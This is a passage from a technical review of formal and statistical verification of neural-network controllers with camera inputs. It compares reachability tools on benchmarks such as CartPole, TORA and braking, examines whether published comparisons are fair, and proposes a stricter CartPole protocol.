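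A later version of the paper adds a braking system and tests four verification backends, the tools that bound the networks' outputs. With the same initial boxes and backend, the deterministic models gave tubes 2 to 637 times smaller than the GANs.

The choice of backend greatly affects both the running time and how much of the initial set can be decided. On the pendulum, interval bounds took about 0.006 s per box and linear bounds about 0.054 s, estimated from the number of boxes each processed in 400 s. But the interval bounds certified nothing, while the linear bounds left only 23 percent of the initial set undecided. The first version of the paper used star sets and took 0.8 to 2.5 s per box on 64 processor cores.

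Geng and colleagues also measured where the remaining overestimation comes from. They compared three tubes: one from 4,096 simulated runs, one that bounds only the plant and uses nearly exact command ranges, and one that bounds both plant and networks. For boxes 1 percent as wide as the initial set, the camera model and controller caused 36 to 62 percent of the excess width on average, depending on the task. For boxes 10 percent as wide, they caused 83 to 96 percent. The bounds on the networks become loose for large boxes because those boxes contain many different images.

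Extra state variables still make the analysis harder. A four-variable braking system adds uncertainty about brake strength and the deceleration without braking. The best splitting rule left 56 percent of the system's initial set undecided after 800 s, and halving all four axes at once left 81 percent undecided.

These proofs apply only to the loop with the learned camera. The first version of the paper extended them to Gym's own images with a conformal margin. Geng and colleagues ran the loop with the learned camera and the loop with Gym's images from the same random starting states, measured the largest distance between the two trajectories, and used these distances to set a margin meant to cover 95 percent of runs. A cell counts as successful if all 100 test runs from it reach the goal, and the table gives the share of successful cells for which they found a proof.

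| Task | Margin | Proved without margin | Proved with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0.093 | 85% | 13% |
| Mountain car | 0.022 | 96% | 94% |
| Pendulum | 0.049 | 93% | 65% |

The distance sums the errors in all state variables, but Geng and colleagues apply the full margin to each variable, so an error in the cart's position can widen the range of the pole's angle. The margin also covers a start drawn at random from the whole initial set, not from each cell, so it could fail for every start in 250 of the pendulum's 5,000 cells. The later version omits the margin and leaves the transfer to the real system for future work.

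### A small controller in place of the image network

*Bridging Dimensions* replaces the camera and the image controller with small surrogate networks that compute a command directly from the state, so it does not need to model images. Geng, Baldauf and colleagues trained these networks to imitate the image controller, enclosed their trajectories with POLAR, the predecessor of POLAR-Express, and widened the enclosure by a conformal margin to account for the imitation error.

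Two kinds of margin were tested on a pendulum, a mountain car and a cart-pole. The first bounds the distance between the two controllers' trajectories, and the analyst adds it once, after computing the reachable tube. The second bounds the difference between the controllers' commands. The analyst applies it at every control step, so the analysis has to assume that the error could act in the worst direction each time.

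The table gives the share of safe cells that each method verified. A cell counts as safe if all ten simulated runs from it end in the goal.

| Method | Pendulum | Mountain car | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogates with trajectory margin | 79% | 72% | 75% |
| Surrogates with command margin | 41% | 27% | 72% |
| Conformal prediction alone | 66% | 47% | 67% |

Each surrogate analysis took about six hours for 14,000 to 50,000 boxes, or about 0.5 to 1.5 s per box. For the mountain car with the trajectory margin, about 2 percent of the cells labeled safe were labeled wrongly, because each had a run that missed the goal. The method's 5 percent error rate allows for such mistakes.

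As with other conformal margins, the 95 percent is an average over repeated calibrations. Each region of the initial set has its own margin, calibrated on only 60 runs. That is enough to be 95 percent confident only that a margin's miss probability is at most about 10 percent.

The central theorem gives a 95 percent probability that the widened tube contains the image controller's entire reachable tube. The conformal bound justifies that probability only for the widened tube containing one random trajectory.

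### Sampling without a camera model

A statistical test doesn't need a surrogate if a simulator can render the images. The holdout test for a miss probability of 1 percent still needs only 1,375 clean runs. The braking system computes up to 238 commands per run, so the test needs at most about 327,000 images. The analyst also has to choose a probability distribution for lighting and weather, because the guarantee covers a random run in random conditions.

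The bottom row of the last table shows a direct method of this kind. In 2023, Geng and colleagues used the same runs and regions for it as for the surrogate methods, but it verified fewer cells than the surrogates with a trajectory margin, probably because it evaluates a whole region at once, while POLAR can separate safe from unsafe cells within the region.

Simulators can also help find failures. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) searched for the most likely sequence of image disturbances that makes a taxiing aircraft fail in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*. Their search found failures caused by more likely disturbances than those found by baseline methods. If such a search finds no failures, that does not guarantee that none exist.

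The braking benchmark provides a rare check of sampling against sound results. Cai and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations in every cell and found no collisions in 6,537 cells. For each of these cells, 5,000 collision-free runs support a miss probability of at most 0.28 percent with $\delta = 10^{-6}$. Akinwande and colleagues later proved 6,536 cells safe and found collisions in one more cell than the earlier study had. If both studies analysed the same loop, sampling missed a collision in only one cell. However, this was an easy case for sampling because the system has only two state variables and the images vary very little.

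### Which results cover the actual images

No sound result in these studies covers the actual image source. The proofs by Katz, Cai, Akinwande and their respective colleagues apply to learned image generators, and the geometric model for the landing aircraft describes an idealised scene. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee links their world model to the camera it replaces.

For the pendulum, mountain car and cart-pole, some guarantees cover the images drawn by the simulator, and all of these guarantees include a statistical step. For the taxiing aircraft and the braking car, sound results cover images produced by learned generators, but no comparable guarantee covers the simulators' own images.

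| Loop | Images | Sound result for a learned camera | Result for the simulator's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing aircraft | 8 × 16, grey | Stays on the runway | Failure search only |
| Braking car, grey | 32 × 32 | Every cell decided | – |
| Braking car, colour | 32 × 32 | 82% of cells decided | – |
| Pendulum, mountain car, cart-pole | 96 × 96, grey | Most successful cells proved | Part of the initial set, with a 95% target |

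None of these guarantees covers a physical camera, because all the images come from simulators. A statistical test based on runs with a real vehicle could cover one without a camera model. For the braking system, 1,375 runs of up to 11.9 s each would take up to about four and a half hours of driving, plus setup time. The test would have to sample starting states and weather at random from the conditions the guarantee is meant to cover.

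## Whether the published comparisons are fair

Published comparisons often involve tools that give different guarantees, analyse slightly different problems and measure running time differently. Some of these differences favour statistical methods, others favour sound ones, and a few are large enough to reverse a ranking.

### Unequal claims

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, who organised the 2024 competition, call GoTube's results "impressive" but add that the comparison with the four sound tools "may not be fair" because GoTube verifies a benchmark only up to a chosen confidence level, here 90 percent. They also stress that the competition doesn't aim to rank tools.

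The 90 percent is GoTube's stated chance of enclosing every trajectory at a given moment, not the share of trajectories that are safe.

Higher confidence takes little extra time if the analyst tests the requirement on fresh runs. The table applies the holdout formula to CartPole, assuming one run takes 5 ms on a single core and the server's 64 cores share the work. The last column shows how large a part of the initial set could produce only failing runs while the guarantee would still hold.

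| Miss probability ε | Confidence | Clean runs | Time on 64 cores | Width of a failing corner, per axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 230 | 0.02 s | 32% |
| 0.01 | 99.9999% | 1,375 | 0.1 s | 32% |
| 0.0001 | 99.9999% | 138,149 | 11 s | 10% |
| 0.000001 | 99.9999% | 13.8 million | 18 min | 3% |

At $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the test would still be faster than GoTube's 40 s, but at $\varepsilon = 0.000001$ it would take almost five times as long as CORA's proof for a smaller initial set.

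GoTube's own guarantee is much harder to strengthen. The algorithm adds samples until it reaches the confidence level at one time step, then moves on to the next. CartPole's requirement covers about 100 control steps. Without further assumptions, 90 percent confidence for all of them together would require 99.9 percent at each step. Under the published formula, the slope estimate would then need about 15 million independent measurements instead of 560.

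### Gaps between time steps

GoTube can miss a violation between its time steps, while sound tools also enclose the states in between. This difference matters more the farther the state can move between two steps.

If GoTube's time steps coincide with the control steps, the sets it computes could miss a safety violation between them. On TORA, the ReLU controller acts once a second, and all variables must stay within ±2. If the rotating arm were at angle 2 with velocity 2 at one step, and at angle 2 with velocity −2 at the next, its angle would peak at 2.5 in between under constant acceleration. Sound tools have proved that no such violation happens on TORA.

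On CartPole, which has no sound proof for the full initial set, the gap hardly matters. The pole's angular velocity must stay within ±0.001, so it can change by at most 0.002 during a control period of 0.02 s. The average acceleration is therefore at most 0.1 rad/s², and it barely changes within the period. Between two steps, the angle can exceed the larger of its two end values by at most about

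$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.02^2}{8} = 0.000005,$$

or half a percent of the limit. The same calculation gives even less for the cart's position and the angular velocity. An analyst who tightens the limits by 1 percent at the control steps therefore covers the time between them too.

### Smaller initial sets

Some of the competition's results cover only part of the benchmark's initial set. The table gives the volume of that part and the number of pieces of that size needed to cover the full set. The last column assumes that the analysis succeeds on every piece and takes as long on each as the published run did.

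| Run | Reduction | Share of volume | Pieces needed | Total time, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuliaReach, quadrotor | 1% of the width on six axes | 10⁻¹² | 10¹² | 300,000 years |
| CORA, CartPole (2026) | 40% of the width on four axes | 2.6% | 81 | 5 hours |
| GoTube, docking | Half the radius | 1/16 | 16 | 14 minutes |
| JuliaReach, docking | Half the velocity range on two axes | 1/4 | 4 | 30 s |

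A "verified" entry in a results table can be misleading. For example, JuliaReach proves the quadrotor property only for starting positions and velocities within ±0.004, instead of ±0.4. The 2024 results table marked this run as verified, with a label for the small initial set, but Sasaki and colleagues list the benchmark as unknown in 2026.

The assumption that every piece succeeds is doubtful, especially for docking. The smaller sets leave out the corners where the spacecraft starts just below the speed limit. If GoTube encloses a corner piece in a ball, as the 2021 version would, the ball includes a state with speed 0.48 where the limit is 0.43, so the property fails before the run begins. JuliaReach's developers split initial sets on other benchmarks, so they would probably have done so here if four pieces had been enough.

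These reductions favour GoTube on docking and favour the sound tools elsewhere. The reports disclose all of them, and each proof is valid for its smaller initial set. The comparisons become unfair when a reader counts ticks or compares running times without checking the initial sets.

### Changed loops

immrax drops the sample-and-hold, which reverses the verdict on the single pendulum. One might expect continuous control to work better, but the hold probably helps here. As the pendulum swings back towards upright, the network presumably reduces its push. With sample-and-hold, the stronger push lasts up to 0.05 s longer, which may be just enough to bring the angle below 1 in time.

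The attitude control result is less clear, because the 2025 report contains the same contradiction as the 2026 one. In the 2025 abstract, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues name attitude control as one of two benchmarks where immrax's result differs from the others, which supports the falsification in the results tables. But neither report describes a violating run for attitude control, though both describe one for the pendulum. The benchmark's description may have caused the confusion, because it ends with the aim of showing that the specification does not hold, although CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all prove that it does. The pendulum is therefore the only clear case of a changed verdict.

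immrax's developers state the change openly. It still makes their running times hard to compare, since immrax doesn't have to compute a new control input at every sampling instant and hold it.

A smaller difference is that JuliaReach treats the acceleration error in the unicycle benchmark, which lies between −0.0001 and 0.0001, as an unknown constant instead of letting it vary over time. This probably matters little, because even without feedback such an error shifts the position by at most 0.005 in 10 s, and the goal region is at least 0.4 wide.

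The TORA description may contain a mistake. It multiplies the sigmoid controller's output $f$ by 11, but CROWN-Reach's developers used $22(f - 0.5)$ in 2024 and noted that the competition actually used this formula. The formulas give different torques, so a newcomer who followed the written description could verify a different control loop without noticing.

### Tuning

Each tool's developers choose its settings separately for each benchmark. JuliaReach's error tolerance ranges from 0.5 for docking to $10^{-9}$ for the pendulums, and CROWN-Reach's developers decide how many parts to cut each axis into. Better settings probably explain much of CORA's speed-up on the quadrotor in 2025. The published times cover only the final run and exclude the time spent finding settings that work.

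Tuning does not weaken a sound tool's guarantee, because any proof the tool finds is valid however many settings were tried. A statistical tool, however, risks an error at every attempt. With five independent attempts at 90 percent confidence, the probability that at least one tube omits a reachable state can be as high as 41 percent. If the analyst keeps whichever attempt passes, the confidence in that result may be well below 90 percent. The GoTube paper sets the tightness factor separately for each benchmark, so the number of attempts matters. Tuning on one set of samples and then running the final settings once on fresh ones would avoid the problem.

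In 2024 the organisers proposed an "out of the box" comparison on unseen benchmarks, with no tuning allowed. The 2026 competition still used the twelve known benchmarks, with separate settings for each.

### What the clock measures

The reported times are wall-clock times, so they depend on how many cores a tool uses. CROWN-Reach analyses its pieces in parallel, while JuliaReach runs them one after another, although Sasaki and colleagues note that the pieces are independent. On 64 cores, JuliaReach could analyse its 240 pieces for TORA in four rounds, which would take about 1.1 s instead of 66 s. That is faster than CROWN-Reach's 2.9 s and GoTube's 5.0 s. The 72 pieces for the less robust double pendulum would take about 23 s instead of 825 s, a third of CROWN-Reach's time. These estimates assume that all pieces take equally long and that the cores don't slow each other down.

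Warm-up runs can matter even more. Wang and colleagues found in 2023 that JuliaReach by default runs each analysis twice and reports only how long the second run took. They used the first run's time instead. One of their problems has the same initial set, goal, number of control steps and network size as the competition's smaller TORA instances, so the results can be roughly compared. The table gives times in seconds, with POLAR-Express running on a single thread.

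| TORA controller | POLAR-Express, 2023 | JuliaReach, first run, 2023 | JuliaReach, competition, 2024 | JuliaReach, competition, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.75 | 19.5 | 1.3 | 0.15 |
| ReLU/tanh | 0.10 | 19.6 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

POLAR-Express is 26 and 196 times as fast as JuliaReach by the first-run times, but JuliaReach is faster on one controller and about equal on the other by the 2026 times. The computers and software versions differ, but the first run probably also includes Julia's compilation time. Compilation delays someone who checks a single controller but adds little to the total time for hundreds. JuliaReach's developers seem to still leave it out of their reported times, since the competition lists times of under a millisecond for some VerticalCAS instances.

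The tools also run in different programming languages, CORA and NNV in MATLAB and JuliaReach in Julia. Very short run times vary by chance too. CROWN-Reach took 0.04 s to falsify one VerticalCAS instance in 2024, 0.05 s in 2025 and 0.20 s in 2026, all on the same type of server.

Failed runs can distort total runtimes. NNV's 2024 results table lists 0.000 s for all eight instances it left undecided, whereas CORA ran for 80 s on docking without deciding it. Adding up the times over all benchmarks would therefore make NNV look faster the more often it failed.

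Unequal hardware doesn't always favour the method a paper proposes. Wang and colleagues ran their α,β-CROWN baseline on a graphics processor and POLAR-Express on an ordinary processor, and POLAR-Express still performed better. This disadvantage makes their result more convincing.

Leaving out training time favours statistical methods that use a surrogate. Hashemi and colleagues' quadcopter analysis takes 160 s without training and more than two hours with it. If Nath and colleagues' Koopman surrogate for the unicycle took an hour to train, it would save time over verification alone only after about 70 analyses. With the same training time, two analyses would be enough for the twelve-variable quadcopter, where verification alone takes 36 minutes. Leaving out training time is therefore reasonable if the surrogate is reused for many analyses, but not if it is used for only one.

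### Errors in sound tools

A sound algorithm's guarantee holds only if its code is correct. Wang and colleagues reported two problems with CORA. On a twelve-variable quadrotor, simulated trajectories left the set CORA computed, so the set was not an enclosure. On a three-variable benchmark, both CORA's enclosures and its simulations differed from those of the other tools. Since the simulations don't use the enclosure algorithm, the second problem may have come from how the model was entered rather than from CORA's set computations.

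It is unclear whether CORA's developers have fixed the quadrotor error, which neither the 2024 nor the 2026 competition report mentions. Some indirect evidence suggests that CORA now handles this kind of system correctly. It has verified the competition's very similar quadrotor every year since 2024, and CROWN-Reach, which uses a different plant solver, reaches the same verdict. But this doesn't rule out an error, because two tools can agree on a verdict even if one tool's reachable set is slightly too small.

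Sampling is a good way to find such mistakes. A single simulated trajectory shows that something is wrong if it falls outside a supposedly sound set by more than the simulation's numerical error. Mathematical proofs about the code would give stronger assurance. Gruenbacher and colleagues list one reachability tool for differential equations built with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof.

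A comparison that treats every sound verdict as certain gives the sound tools too much credit, because their code can be wrong. Statistical tools can also have bugs, and their guarantees have statistical limits even when the code is correct, so errors in sound tools don't make the two kinds of guarantee equivalent.

### Who runs the tools and chooses the problems

Developers are usually better at getting results from their own tool than from a competitor's. Wang and colleagues ran six competing tools themselves and tried to tune each to produce similarly tight sets. For tools that failed, they reported the best setting they could find.

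NNV's results show the limits of this approach. On the problem that matches the smaller TORA instances, Wang and colleagues list NNV's result as unknown for both the sigmoid and the ReLU/tanh controller, after 6 to 10 s. In the 2024 competition, NNV's own developers verified both controllers in 282 to 411 s by splitting the initial set into hundreds of pieces. NNV can therefore verify this problem, though far more slowly than POLAR-Express. A newer version of NNV may also explain part of the difference between its two sets of results.

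Gruenbacher and colleagues ran Flow\* and CAPD themselves, so the same caution applies to their report that both failed on a cart-pole with a recurrent network. This problem doesn't arise in the competition, where each team submits its own tool.

The organisers acknowledge that competition benchmarks can also favour certain tools. They introduced CartPole in 2024, when GoTube joined, and GoTube's description in that year's report gives CartPole as an example of a system the tool can handle. CORA's developers created the training method behind the more robust navigation network. The benchmarks may still be suitable, since CartPole tests long runs, which matter in practice, and the more robust navigation network is easier to verify for every tool that succeeds on it.

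The format may also put GoTube at a disadvantage, because all twelve initial sets are boxes or line segments, whereas Gruenbacher and colleagues' experiments started from balls.

### A fair comparison on CartPole

CartPole is the best place to try a stricter comparison, because GoTube has verified it on the full initial set and no sound tool has. A fair protocol could work as follows:

1. Every tool analyses the full initial set, with the cart's position and the pole's angle within ±0.1 and both velocities within ±0.05. If a tool succeeds only on a smaller set, the organisers publish that set's share of the volume and list the benchmark as unknown.
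2. The network acts every 0.02 s, and its output stays constant in between. The organisers publish simulated trajectories from the centre and the 16 corners of the initial set, and each team first checks that its model reproduces them. This would expose a changed control rule or a wrongly scaled output.
3. Statistical tools use a uniform distribution over the initial set, with $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$. A run counts as a miss if it breaks any limit at any moment between 8 and 10 s. Limits tightened by 1 percent at the control steps cover the gaps.
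4. Developers tune their tools on variants of the benchmark, for example with a slightly longer pole. The organisers then run the final settings once on a version that the developers have not seen.
5. The results include the time of the first run, the median of several later runs, the total processor time and any training time. They also include the time of runs that end without a verdict.
6. The organisers search for starting states that break the requirement or produce trajectories outside a computed set.

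A statistical tool can meet the third condition with 138,149 runs that all succeed, or about 69 million network evaluations. Any sound proof meets it automatically. The verdict table should still show the two guarantees separately, because the statistical one can hold even if the controller fails from every state in a corner of the initial set that is a tenth of the set's width on each axis.

The search in the last step looks for exactly this kind of corner. For each starting state $x_0$, let

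$$g(x_0) = \max_{8 \le t \le 10} \frac{\max\big(|x_1(t)|,\, |x_3(t)|,\, |x_4(t)|\big)}{0.001},$$

where $x_1$ is the cart's position, $x_3$ the pole's angle and $x_4$ its angular velocity. A value above 1 means that the run breaks the requirement. The search starts from the 16 corners and from the random runs with the highest values, then moves each starting state in whichever direction increases $g$.

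Random sampling needs 10,000 runs on average to hit a failing region that has probability 0.0001. A directed search may need far fewer if $g$ rises gradually towards that region, but it can miss a narrow spike in $g$. If the search finds a violation, the organisers can confirm it by enclosing that single run with sets, as CORA and JuliaReach already do. Once the violation is confirmed, CartPole counts as falsified for every tool.

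The organisers can use the same search to test the computed sets, looking for the trajectory that gets furthest outside them. A confirmed escape from a sound tool's enclosure means there is an error in the code or the model. An escape from a GoTube tube could also come from an unlucky draw of samples or from slopes that were too low. A tube with only a miss probability allows some escapes, so the organisers would need fresh random runs to tell whether they are too frequent.
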